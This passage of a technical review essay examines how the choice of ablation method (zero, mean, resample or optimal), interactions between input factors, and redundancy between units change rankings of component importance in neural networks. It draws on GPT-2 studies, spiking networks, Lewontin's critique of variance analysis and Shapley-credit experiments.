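The researchers' own theory contains the same factor. It splits a block's activation into varying content and a constant substrate, and predicts that the swap index will be twice the zero index when there is no substrate. In their simulation of that case, the swap index was 1.035 and the zero index was 0.501.

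The measured ratio is too uncertain to establish that the true ratio exceeds 2. The 95% interval for the swap index runs from 0.13 to 0.24. A rerun on the same pairs gave a swap index of 0.170 and a ratio of 2.2. When the rule for choosing donors was varied, from the single nearest prompt to a random one, the swap index ranged from 0.124 to 0.189 and the ratio from about 1.6 to 2.4.

A factor of 2 that applies to all blocks also cannot reorder them. With a linear readout, the swap and zero rankings differ only if blocks differ in how large their constant part is relative to their variation. The sign of the difference between the indices shows which part is larger, so that part of the claim about content still holds. On factual recall, the first MLP block's influence comes mainly from its variation, while on indirect object identification it comes mainly from its constant level. But "content"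 here means any variation that affects the output. Finding out which property of the prompt this variation carries required donors that shared either the subject or the relation of a fact, a design described in the next section.

An experiment with other donors also weakens the idea that the damage comes from a competing fact. For the first MLP block, activations from indirect-object prompts gave a swap index of 0.196 on factual recall, about the same as activations from other factual prompts. Gaussian noise gave 0.101, so real activations are evidently more disruptive than this noise, but they don't need to come from a factual prompt.

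Ratios well above 2 are harder to explain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first MLP block has a ratio of 5.37 on factual recall. For GPT-2 small, the rerun with mean ablation gives these figures:

| Block | Swap index | Mean-ablation index | Zero index | Swap / zero | Swap / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP block | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention block, tenth layer | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

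The attention block has a more unusual ratio than the first MLP block, which stands out for the size of its effects. If the readout were linear, zeroing would also do at least as much damage as mean ablation, but mean ablation does more damage in both blocks. This could be sampling error for the first MLP block, since the interval for its mean-ablation index starts at 0.078. The attention block's interval is 0.022 to 0.033, far above its zeroing index of 0.009.

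The later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly to the attention block. They may amplify a signal that points to a wrong answer, as the content interpretation suggests, or their output may degrade when they receive a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. The two indices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Guo and colleagues present the mean-ablation results as a check on their classification, because the swap index is again larger for both blocks. This is a weak test because, with a linear readout and random donors, swapping does twice the damage of mean ablation for every block that has any effect, so the difference is always positive. They also attribute the smaller difference to mean ablation being gentler than zeroing. But a gentler deletion would make the difference larger, and in their data mean ablation was harsher than zeroing.

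### Keeping only the highest-ranked blocks

The pruning test compares how useful the rankings are. Guo and colleagues kept the highest-ranked blocks of GPT-2 small, zeroed the others at the last position, and measured how often the model still preferred the correct answer on factual recall. The intact model does so 91.2% of the time. In each cell below, the second figure is the share of the intact model's average preference that remains.

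| Ranking | 2 blocks kept | 4 blocks kept | 8 blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zero ablation, average drop | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Size of the block's output | 64.2%, 37.6% | 64.2%, 36.0% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random choice | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

With two blocks, the swap ranking was 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the zero-ablation ranking, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 18.6. However, the pair chosen by zero ablation did slightly worse than an average random pair, so it is a weak baseline. With four blocks, the zero-ablation ranking was more accurate. With eight, the two were equally accurate, although the swap ranking preserved more of the preference.

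The test also compares the swap index with an average drop, not with the zero index. The two blocks kept under the swap ranking were the first MLP block and the tenth-layer attention block. The zero index also ranks the first MLP block at the top, so ranking by that index would have kept it too. The swap ranking's advantage when two blocks are kept is therefore poor evidence that replacing activations works better than deleting them.

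Tests that keep a few components and remove everything else can depend heavily on how they remove it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the effects of removing the components behind individual transformer predictions, and of keeping only those components. Zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the researchers removed the components. When they kept only those components, the model still made the same prediction in 33% of cases with the rest set to zero, but in only 3% with the rest resampled. Zeroing the rest also removes components that normally push against the prediction, which can make the kept set look better than it is. Guo and colleagues used only zeros for the blocks they removed, so their percentages might be quite different under resampling.

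### Optimal ablation

If the choice of replacement affects the result, researchers need a reason to choose one over another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by asking how well a network could perform without a component if everything else stayed the same. They separate the damage caused by losing the information that the component supplied, which they call deletion, from the damage caused by false information in the replacement, which they call spoofing.

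For example, suppose a network relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%. The extra damage comes from the misleading value rather than from the loss of the component.

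Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x | do(h = a)), M(x))]

Here h is the component's activation, and L measures how far the altered output is from the original. No replacement that ignores the current input has a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses for constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent.

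With squared loss and a linear readout, the best constant is the mean, so optimal ablation ranks units exactly as mean and resample ablation do. With a nonlinear readout, the three rankings can differ. In the earlier example, the unit is h = A and the network outputs h², which is always 1 because A is either 1 or −1. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the unit never takes, and changes the output by 1. Resample and optimal ablation both insert 1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged.

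Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The last two figures suggest that resampling did nearly twice the damage of mean ablation for a typical component, which is close to the ratio for a linear readout with squared loss. But optimal and mean ablation would do equal damage in that case, so the typical readout here must be more complex.

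They also compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Zero ablation agreed least, as expected if components differ in their constant parts. But the choice of benchmark may have contributed to this result, because counterfactual ablation also preserves whatever the sentences have in common.

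Optimal ablation has two limits as a measure of importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant may bring into use mechanisms that the network did not previously rely on for the task. The method also gives little information about the value of a component's constant level, since it can supply a suitable one. This second limit is an advantage when comparing the method with variance shares, which also leave out the constant level.

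### How much the choice matters in other studies

Several studies find that removing a set of important components does about as much total damage as replacing their activations. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between runs.

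These checks show that an important set of units stays important, but not that its members keep their order. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests an ordering more directly. It ranks heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, then checks how well the ranking identifies a known group of backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. Even with mean ablation, the ranking misses many backup heads, more because of redundancy than because of the replacement value.

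### Responses that change with the size of the intervention

Each ablation changes a unit's activation by a particular amount, so it samples one point on the curve that relates the activation to the output. If the curves of two units cross, which unit has the larger effect depends on the size of the change. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of such curves for individual neurons, where a neuron is a single number in the output of an attention head, not a neuron in an MLP block.

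They studied translation from English to French in Llama 3.2 3B. For every neuron, they measured how much its average activation differed between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. They multiplied this difference by the slope of the correct answer's score to predict the neuron's effect. They then sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest predicted effects and, in prompts without examples, added the activation difference to each at various strengths.

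Some of these neurons lowered the score of the correct answer, although all had large positive predictions. The score did not change in proportion to the strength, and the best strength differed between neurons. Neurons also interacted when two were changed together. In their July 2026 abstract, Ernst and colleagues describe the nonlinear effects as substantial and specific to individual neurons.

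Choosing 64 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B by their predicted effects and giving them all the same relative strength produced an average accuracy of 66% on six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Repeatedly re-estimating the effects, and adjusting both the choice of neurons and their individual strengths, raised it to 89%.

The slopes of these single-neuron curves change, which can make the previous section's conversion formula fail, and an effect estimated from one slope can even have the wrong sign. However, the curves come from a sample of neurons in one model on one task, and the experiment added a chosen signal instead of removing an existing one. It also used a modified slope, designed to be more stable than the exact one, which may have caused some of the wrong signs. Measuring each neuron's response at the activation differences that a given input factor produces would show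 whether the curves bend enough to change the ranking for that factor.

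## How interactions between input factors change the ranking

A unit's response to one input factor may depend on the value of another, so a ranking of units can depend on which factors an experimenter varies together, the range of values used, and the ablation method.

### Units that respond to a combination

The unit h3 = AB from the four-unit network responds only to whether its two factors match, and neither factor alone explains any of its variance. Yet if a network's task is to report whether A and B match, and no other unit carries this information, mean-ablating h3 reduces the network's accuracy to chance. An experimenter who varied contrast (A) only in sharp pictures would mistake h3 for an ordinary contrast unit, although its response to contrast reverses in blurred pictures.

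The table compares h3 with three other units. As before, A and B are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance.

| Unit | First-order share of A | Total share of A | Shapley effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 if A and B are both +1, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

First-order shares rank AB last, so a researcher who selected units by them would discard it. Total shares rank it equal to a unit that follows A alone. This is correct for predicting the effect of patching, since redrawing A changes both units equally, but it does not show that AB's response to A depends on B. A unit can also have a high total share for hue only because hue changes its response to blur, which may be why total shares did poorly in Kharyuk and colleagues' masking test. Shapley effects give the last three units the same score, although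 one adds the factors, one multiplies them, and one detects a coincidence.

The first-order and total shares together distinguish all four units, but they may not be enough when there are more factors. For example, AB + CD and AC + BD have the same first-order shares, total shares and Shapley effects, though they combine different pairs of factors. Telling them apart requires a separate share for each pair.

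Units like AB are probably rarer than coincidence detectors, at least in the layer that first combines the two factors. Suppose a unit adds weighted signals from A and B and applies a ReLU, or any other function that never falls as its input rises. If the weight on A is positive, raising A cannot lower the activation at any value of B. So if A affects the unit, the average activation must vary with A, which gives A a first-order share. A unit in a later layer can respond to A without a first-order share of A, for example by adding the outputs of two coincidence detectors, one for A = B = +1 and one for A = B = −1.

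### Spiking networks with two input channels

In *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task in which only the combination of two inputs is informative. The units communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Each unit adds up incoming spikes, and this total decays over time. When it reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a spike. The two input channels represent senses such as sight and hearing, and each signals left, right or neither at every time step. The network must report the overall direction.

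In the full architecture, each channel feeds its own 30 units, and both groups feed 30 multimodal units, which pass their signals to the output. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks without multimodal units and networks in which an extra layer for each channel replaced them. All three types had about the same number of trainable parameters.

In the classical version of the task, both channels favour the correct direction. In the comodulation version, each channel contains as many left signals as right ones, so neither channel alone gives any information about the correct direction. At some randomly chosen steps, however, both channels signal the correct direction. The table gives the mean test accuracy.

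| Task | Multimodal units | No multimodal units | Extra single-channel layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Comodulation | 96.0% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Without multimodal units, the output is the sum of one quantity computed from the first channel and another from the second. This sum contains no interaction between the channels, but in the comodulation task the direction appears only in that interaction. A multimodal unit's threshold makes it nonlinear, so it can respond more strongly to two simultaneous signals than to the same signals at different times.

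The comparison shows that this task requires the layer of multimodal units. Individual units in the layer may still have nonzero first-order shares, because units that add weighted inputs and apply a threshold usually respond somewhat to each channel alone.

Interactions may also matter little in many ordinary tasks. Ghosh and colleagues simulated a predator that uses two channels to detect prey and judge its direction. They compared the best possible observer with the best observer that only adds evidence across channels, using 2,836 combinations of settings that made the task neither too easy nor too hard. The best possible observer had a median advantage of 0.73 percentage points and a maximum of 13.7. But with five channels and six directions, its advantage reached about 30 points when the prey rarely gave cues.

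### Ablating units by their additivity

To find out which individual units mattered, Ghosh and colleagues calculated each multimodal unit's additivity, a measure from experiments on animals:

additivity = f(both channels) / [ f(first channel alone) + f(second channel alone) ]

Here f is the strength of the unit's response. A value of 1 means that the responses add, and a higher value, called super-additive, means that the unit's response to the combination is greater than the sum of its responses to the parts. Most units in the trained networks were super-additive, and some spiked only when both channels were active.

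Additivity measures interaction by comparing the combination with the absence of each channel, while a variance share averages over every combination in the experiment. The coincidence detector in the first table does not respond to either factor alone, so its additivity is infinite, but the interaction accounts for only a third of its variance.

The researchers then ablated growing numbers of units, starting with either the most or the least additive, in two versions of the prey task. In dense detection, the prey gives frequent but unreliable cues, and networks without multimodal units do just as well as networks that have them. In sparse detection, the cues are reliable but rare, and multimodal units improve accuracy.

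Removing the least additive units did the most damage on dense detection, while removing the most additive units did the most damage on sparse detection. The classical task resembled dense detection, and comodulation resembled sparse detection. The relationship between a unit's measured interaction and its importance therefore reversed depending on whether the task rewarded detecting coincidences.

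However, these units may be important because of properties other than additivity. In simulations of single units, weaker input weights and faster loss of the accumulated total both increased additivity, so the least additive units tend to be those that receive strong input and accumulate it over a long time. When Ghosh and colleagues ranked units by these properties directly, removing units with strong inputs or long memories harmed performance on both tasks. Removing units with short memories did comparable damage only on sparse detection, which is consistent with these units acting as coincidence detectors. Ghosh and colleagues describe additivity as a proxy for properties that are harder to measure in animals.

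The order of removal does not seem to cause the pattern, because the researchers got similar results when they estimated each unit's ablation Shapley credit from random combinations of ablated units. They did not calculate variance shares for the same units.

### Separating subject from relation in a language model

A fact has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as "is owned by". The answer depends on both, so a language model must combine them somewhere. To find the blocks involved, Guo and colleagues varied the subject and relation separately and together. They built 150 prompts from 47 subjects that each appear in at least three relations, then formed 141 pairs of prompts for each of three conditions: the donor prompt differed from the original in both subject and relation, in the subject only, or in the relation only.

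For the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the swap index was 0.214 when the subject and relation both differed. Holding the relation fixed reduced it to 0.081, while holding the subject fixed reduced it only to 0.172. For the tenth-layer attention block, holding the subject fixed reduced the index from 0.067 to 0.014, while holding the relation fixed made little difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that the first MLP block mainly carries information about the relation and the attention block mainly carries information about the subject.

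Their inference relies on the earlier additive model, in which a block's activity has a subject part, a relation part and unrelated variation, but no term for the combination. They argue that a modest interaction would not distort the inference, because it would raise the scores for both kinds of donor equally and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. This holds if subject and relation are independent, but the same cancellation can hide an interaction. If a block responded only to the combination, like h3, changing either factor would have the same effect as changing both. The difference between the two scores would be zero, as it would be for a block that responded to neither factor.

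The three scores for the first MLP block show that it is not such a block. With a linear readout and independent factors, Jansen's identity allows us to divide the index into parts:

- 0.214 − 0.081 = 0.133 comes from the relation alone.
- 0.214 − 0.172 = 0.042 comes from the subject alone.
- The remaining 0.039 comes from the interaction and unrelated variation together.

The interaction would therefore account for at most 18% of the index. This limit is rough because each score comes from 141 pairs and the factors are unlikely to be fully independent. For the attention block, the same calculation gives 0.053 for the subject alone and leaves 0.014 for everything else.

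The matching of donors could also bias the comparison. Original and donor differed more in their preference for the correct answer when they shared a subject than when they shared a relation, by a median ratio of 1.63. If looser matching increases the damage from a swap, it would raise the first MLP block's score for same-subject donors, which is already the higher of its two scores, and so exaggerate the contrast. Guo and colleagues think the difference in matching makes this block's result conservative, but by this reasoning it would make the attention block's result conservative instead. The bias is probably small, because the first MLP block's index showed no clear trend when the researchers loosened the matching in a separate test.

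The first MLP block's index also varies greatly between relations. Measured against the output variance of all prompts, it was 0.93 for ownership, 0.57 for occupation and 0.35 for genre, but no more than 0.10 for half of the 22 relations tested. The earlier Yahoo example concerns ownership, the relation with the highest index. A different mix of relations in the prompts could therefore give the block a very different score in the same model.

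### Lewontin's objection to variance shares

Geneticists have long debated how heritability, the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences, depends on the conditions sampled. Some researchers took a high heritability to mean that changing the environment would have little effect on the trait. The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised this inference in 1974, in an article reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). A trait can have a heritability of 1 in one population and still change completely in a new environment. Otherwise, he points out, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

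His argument begins with a single outcome, such as a wall. If two people lay the bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting their bricks. But if one person only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick does not show how much of the wall each of them built. The same applies to a unit that multiplies its factors. When h3 equals 1, no part of that 1 belongs to A rather than B. Its Shapley effects of 0.5 each come from a rule that divides credit equally, and they do not measure two separate contributions.

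Researchers usually avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead of a single outcome. Lewontin objects that the result is "local", because it depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains. Suppose one plant variety grows taller than another in the cold but shorter in the heat. A sample of mostly cold places would show a strong effect of genotype and little interaction. Across the full range of temperatures, the two varieties might have the same average height, and the interaction would be large.

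A factor's variance share also does not predict how the variance will change when that factor is fixed at a particular value. The contrast unit A + AB has a variance of 2, and blur has a first-order share of 0. Yet keeping every picture sharp doubles the variance to 4, because the unit then equals 2A, and keeping every picture blurred reduces it to 0.

Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of the factors simply add, because a change in one factor then has the same effect at every value of the other, and the mix of conditions no longer matters. He considers this uncommon. In his counterexample, fruit fly larvae were raised at three temperatures, and the survival curves of different genotypes often crossed.

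### What a wider range does to the same units

To calculate how far this objection applies to network units, suppose two units each have a readout weight of 1: the contrast unit A + AB and an additive unit, A + 2B. B stays at +1 or −1, and the range of A widens from ±1 to ±3 without any change to the network.

| Unit and range of A | First-order share of A | Total share of A | Patching, A redrawn | Total share of B | Patching, B redrawn |
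|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + AB, ±1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A + AB, ±3 | 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 0.5 | 18 |
| A + 2B, ±1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| A + 2B, ±3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 18 | 0.31 | 8 |

The contrast unit ranks above the additive unit by first-order share of A at the narrow range, but below it at the wide one. It ranks first at both ranges by total share of A and under patching, where it leads by two to one.

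Widening the range of A changes the causal ranking of the units for B. The effect of patching B through the contrast unit rises from 2 to 18, which moves that unit ahead of the additive unit, whose effect is 8. B's influence on the contrast unit is proportional to the size of A, so any average of that influence over inputs depends on A's range. When factors interact, Lewontin's objection therefore applies to patching scores as well as to variance shares.

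The additive unit also shows a limit to Lewontin's exception. Additivity makes a factor's effect independent of the other factor's range, but the factor's share of the variance still depends on that range. The effect of patching B stays at 8, while B's total share falls from 0.8 to 0.31 because A now contributes more to the unit's variance.

The size of an interaction also depends on how often each input value occurs. Suppose a unit is 1 when two independent signals are both present and 0 otherwise, and each signal is present with probability p. Each signal's first-order share of the variance is p / (1 + p). If the signals are present 10% of the time, these shares are 0.09, and the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance. If they are present 90% of the time, the shares are 0.47, and the interaction accounts for only 5%. Each signal's Shapley effect is 0.5 in both cases, so it does not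 reflect this difference.

Widening a factor's range can also activate a silent unit. For example, a ReLU unit that receives A − 2 outputs zero whenever A lies between −1 and 1, so it has no variance to attribute. If the range extends to 3, the unit's output varies, and A explains all of its variance.

### Choosing what to compare with

The philosopher Robert Northcott argues that causal strength always depends on the alternative under consideration. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines it as the difference between two outcomes:

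strength of a cause = E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is the alternative level, and W is the background conditions, which should stay as constant as possible.

His main example is a farmer who grows three strains of corn with three fertilisers, using each strain and each fertiliser on a third of the plants. The effects of strain and fertiliser add without interacting, and fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance in height that the two produce. If the farmer can either switch every plant to the best strain or raise the proportion receiving the best fertiliser to 40%, the strain adds 5 cm on average and the fertiliser adds 3 cm. If the options are instead to give two-thirds of the plants the best strain or half of them the best fertiliser, the gains are 2.5 cm and 7.5 cm. Ranking the factors by variance share puts fertiliser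 first in both cases, which is wrong in the first.

Activation patching between two chosen prompts follows Northcott's definition closely. When an experimenter patches a unit from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the result concerns those two landmarks and that unit. Averaging over randomly redrawn factors makes the result more general but also dependent on how often each value occurs.

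One objection to this definition is that it requires an outcome that did not occur, whereas analysis of variance (ANOVA) uses only observed data. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, replies that every controlled experiment relies on judging such alternatives. Estimating a causal strength may also require only two cells of a table of results, while ANOVA needs the whole table. The objection is even weaker for networks, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same input with and without the change.

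### How much of the objection remains

The best reply to Lewontin is that a result can be local and still be causal. Egeland argues that a non-zero heritability makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait, because it satisfies association, manipulability and counterfactual dependence, which are three characteristic properties of causation. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* interprets heritability in the standard model as reflecting how much the trait's variance would change if genetic differences were eliminated. When genes and environment interact or vary together, ANOVA estimates this effect incorrectly, but an explicit causal model can still give the effect of a particular intervention.

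This reply is stronger for networks than for populations because an experimenter can often set a network's input factors and draw them independently. When the factors are drawn this way, by Jansen's identity, a factor's total share supports the claim that the factor causes the unit's activation to vary under the stated conditions, even when the factors interact.

Instead of variance shares, Lewontin recommends measuring the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He considers this impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. With a network, however, an experimenter can run the same photograph through at many combinations of contrast and blur and record each unit's activation every time. From that table, the experimenter can recalculate the variance shares for any mix of the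 tested conditions. If the readout is linear, the experimenter can also use its weights with the table to calculate the patching effects.

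## How redundancy between units changes the ranking

When several units carry the same signal, ablating one of them may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses it. Ablation can therefore miss important units. Variance shares can lead to the opposite error of picking out unimportant ones. A unit's own responses don't show whether other units carry the same signal, even when recorded for every combination of input factors.

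### Two identical units

Suppose two hidden units both equal A, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the output is the sign of their sum (0 if the sum is 0). Setting either unit to zero does not change the output, because the other unit keeps the sign the same. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 on every input. Zeroing the units one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, although the output depends only on these two units.

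Resample ablation detects both units. The resampled value differs from the original half the time. When it does, the two units cancel and the output changes by 1, so the mean squared change is 0.5. But with a third copy, resampling one unit would have no effect, because the other two would still determine the output.

Ablation Shapley credit identifies the units in both cases. Removing a unit does no damage until no other copy remains, when it does all the damage. Across all removal orders, each copy is removed last equally often, so two copies get half the credit each and three copies get a third each. The table compares these networks with one that has a single unit and one whose output averages a pair of units instead of taking the sign. Damage is the mean squared change in output.

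| Output | Total share of A in each unit | Zero one unit | Resample one unit | Zero all units | Credit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of two copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sign of three copies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average of two copies | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The variance share is 1 in every row because it does not depend on the number of copies or the readout. In the last row, where the readout is linear, zeroing one copy still changes the output, though by less than half as much as zeroing both. Duplication therefore hides a unit's effect completely only when the later layers also respond nonlinearly, as the sign function does.

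Credits also have a drawback, because each copy's credit shrinks as the number of copies grows. Ten copies would get 0.1 each, so a ranking by credit could put all ten below a unit with no copies and a credit of 0.2, even though the group matters five times as much as that unit.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation behind most ablation experiments. On that theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. When two causes are each sufficient for an event, which philosophers call overdetermination, the event depends on neither, so researchers who test one component at a time will systematically miss both.

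### Estimating ablation Shapley credits

Computing a unit's exact credit requires measuring the network's performance under every combination of ablated units. Nineteen units have 524,288 combinations, so researchers usually estimate credits by sampling. They ablate all the units one after another in a random order and record how much the performance changes at each step. A unit's estimated credit is the average change from ablating it, taken over many random orders.

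Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters (channels) before its output layer, using mean ablation and two shortcuts. First, because removing a random 10% of the filters breaks the network, they stopped each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining filters as contributing nothing. Second, they stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval placed it inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples about elevenfold, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from full sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes exact computation as requiring too much computing to be practical and still uses this sampling rule.

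Even with the shortcuts, the calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. It used 3,000 removal orders, most of which ended after fewer than 1,500 removals. That makes roughly 4.5 million evaluations, each on 128 images. The paper gives ten times that number, which does not match its other figures. Ablating every filter once on a single batch would take 17,216 evaluations.

Shapley effects, which divide a unit's variance among a few input factors, take much less computation than ablation Shapley credits for a large network, because the same recorded activations can be used for every unit. Unlike Shapley effects, ablation Shapley credits can be negative, because removing a harmful unit improves performance. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative credits from a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of faces, which raised its accuracy for Black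 women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

In Inception-v3, ablating the ten filters with the highest credits lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating the top twenty lowered it to 8%, and ablating the top thirty lowered it to chance. Ablating twenty random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance for single classes, such as zebra or carousel. Removing the filters with the highest credits lowered the score for a class more than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects. Redundancy would produce this result, but so would coarse measurement. Ghorbani and Zou scored each class on 25 pictures, so a single ablation can change the score only in steps of four percentage points, and many filters probably tie at zero. Each credit is an average over many sets of ablations, which breaks the ties. The test also removed filters in groups, which favours a measure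 calculated from groups.

Another of their experiments varied redundancy by training the face classifier again with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so should encourage filters to back one another up. The credits moved closer to zero, and removing the most valuable filters did less harm. But removing the top thirty still destroyed the network's performance, so the backup was far from complete.

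### A neuron that single lesions miss

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single-site and multi-site lesions in a network small enough to trace by hand. The network, which an evolutionary algorithm had produced to play the arcade game Space Invaders, had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions. The researchers disconnected each neuron and cut each connection one at a time, then estimated ablation Shapley credits from 1,000 random orders.

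Computing the credits took about 1.1 million games, 16 for each of roughly 70,000 combinations of lesions. The single lesions took more than half as many games, because scores vary so much between games that the researchers repeated each set of 16 games 512 times. When the performance score is this noisy, sampling many combinations adds relatively less computation than it does in an image classifier.

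Neuron 0 had the highest credit, yet lesioning it alone had almost no effect on the score. The two methods also disagreed about which neurons hinder the network. Single lesions pointed to neurons 4 and −5, while the credits pointed to neuron −4. (Negative numbers label inputs.)

Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, although removing the whole neuron, along with this connection and ten others, did no damage. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and the self-connection suppresses it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the network keeps choosing to do nothing. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restores the score.

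Single lesions are misleading here because of cancellation, not duplication. Fakhar and Hilgetag distinguished the two with an interaction score, which is the joint credit of a pair minus the credit of each member when the other is missing. For the two identical units with the sign readout, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative score indicates overlap. The game-playing network had a few strongly overlapping pairs of connections, but its most prominent interaction was positive, between the self-connection and the connection from neuron −4.

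The mechanism explains the results for connections better than it explains neuron 0's own credit. Lesioning the neuron always removes both connections together, which should be harmless, so its high credit must come from combinations in which other neurons are also missing. Any Shapley credit based on ablation has this limitation, because it averages over damaged networks, where a unit can matter even if it matters little in the intact network.

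Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to the credits. A measure of activity can therefore match the results of single ablations while both differ from the results of multi-site lesions.

### Relevance and replaceability

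If a channel can be removed without harm, either the task does not need its signal or other channels can supply it. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured these two properties separately in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, training each network five times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They calculated three main quantities for every channel:

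- Input capture is ½ · log(1 + s/s₀), where s is the variance of the channel's weighted input and s₀ is the median of s in the layer. Within a layer, it ranks channels by variance.
- Peer overlap is the average of −½ · log(1 − ρ²) over the other channels in the layer, where ρ is the correlation between the two channels.
- Task information applies the same formula to the correlation between the channel's mean activation and the network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

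Input capture and task information were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.01 within layers. In untrained versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the correlation was about 0.7, so it falls during training.

Safaai and colleagues then ablated 2,720 channels one at a time without retraining. Ablating channels with low input capture tended to do less damage, but the correlation was only 0.125. Adding a measure of how well a few peers predict the channel raised it to 0.171. Among pairs of channels with matched input capture, ablating the one with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In a larger set of channels, input capture and peer overlap together explained less than 4% of the variation in damage. Redundancy, as they measured it, had only a small effect on the damage from single ablations.

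Replacing a channel's activation with a linear prediction from eight of its peers produced a larger effect. Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, this replacement reduced the increase in 84.3% of cases and eliminated a median of 68.7% of it. More accurate predictions eliminated more of the increase, even among channels with similar task information.

This shows that the peers contain much of the missing information, but not that the network uses it when the channel is gone, because the researchers calculated the prediction and inserted it themselves. Without the inserted prediction, the later layers still have their old weights, which may not extract the signal from the peers. Similarly, in the pair with the averaging readout, each unit is a perfect copy of the other, yet zeroing one still changes the output.

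Peers may have mattered more in the pruning experiments because the network was briefly retrained after channels were removed, which allows later layers to adjust to the loss. Scores based on input capture and peer overlap preserved 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points more accuracy than scores based on task information, averaged over a range of pruning levels. Input capture contributed to this advantage, so it does not measure the effect of redundancy alone. In VGG-16, ranking channels by the size of their weights worked better than either type of score.

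These results are a problem for any importance score that combines relevance and replaceability. A low single-ablation score can mean that a channel is irrelevant or that other channels compensate for its loss, and these cases imply different things about what the network computes. In one ResNet-18 layer, ranking channels by one score instead of two changed the keep-or-remove decision for about 26% of them. Variance shares measure neither relevance nor replaceability, so two channels with the same share of variance from blur can differ in both.

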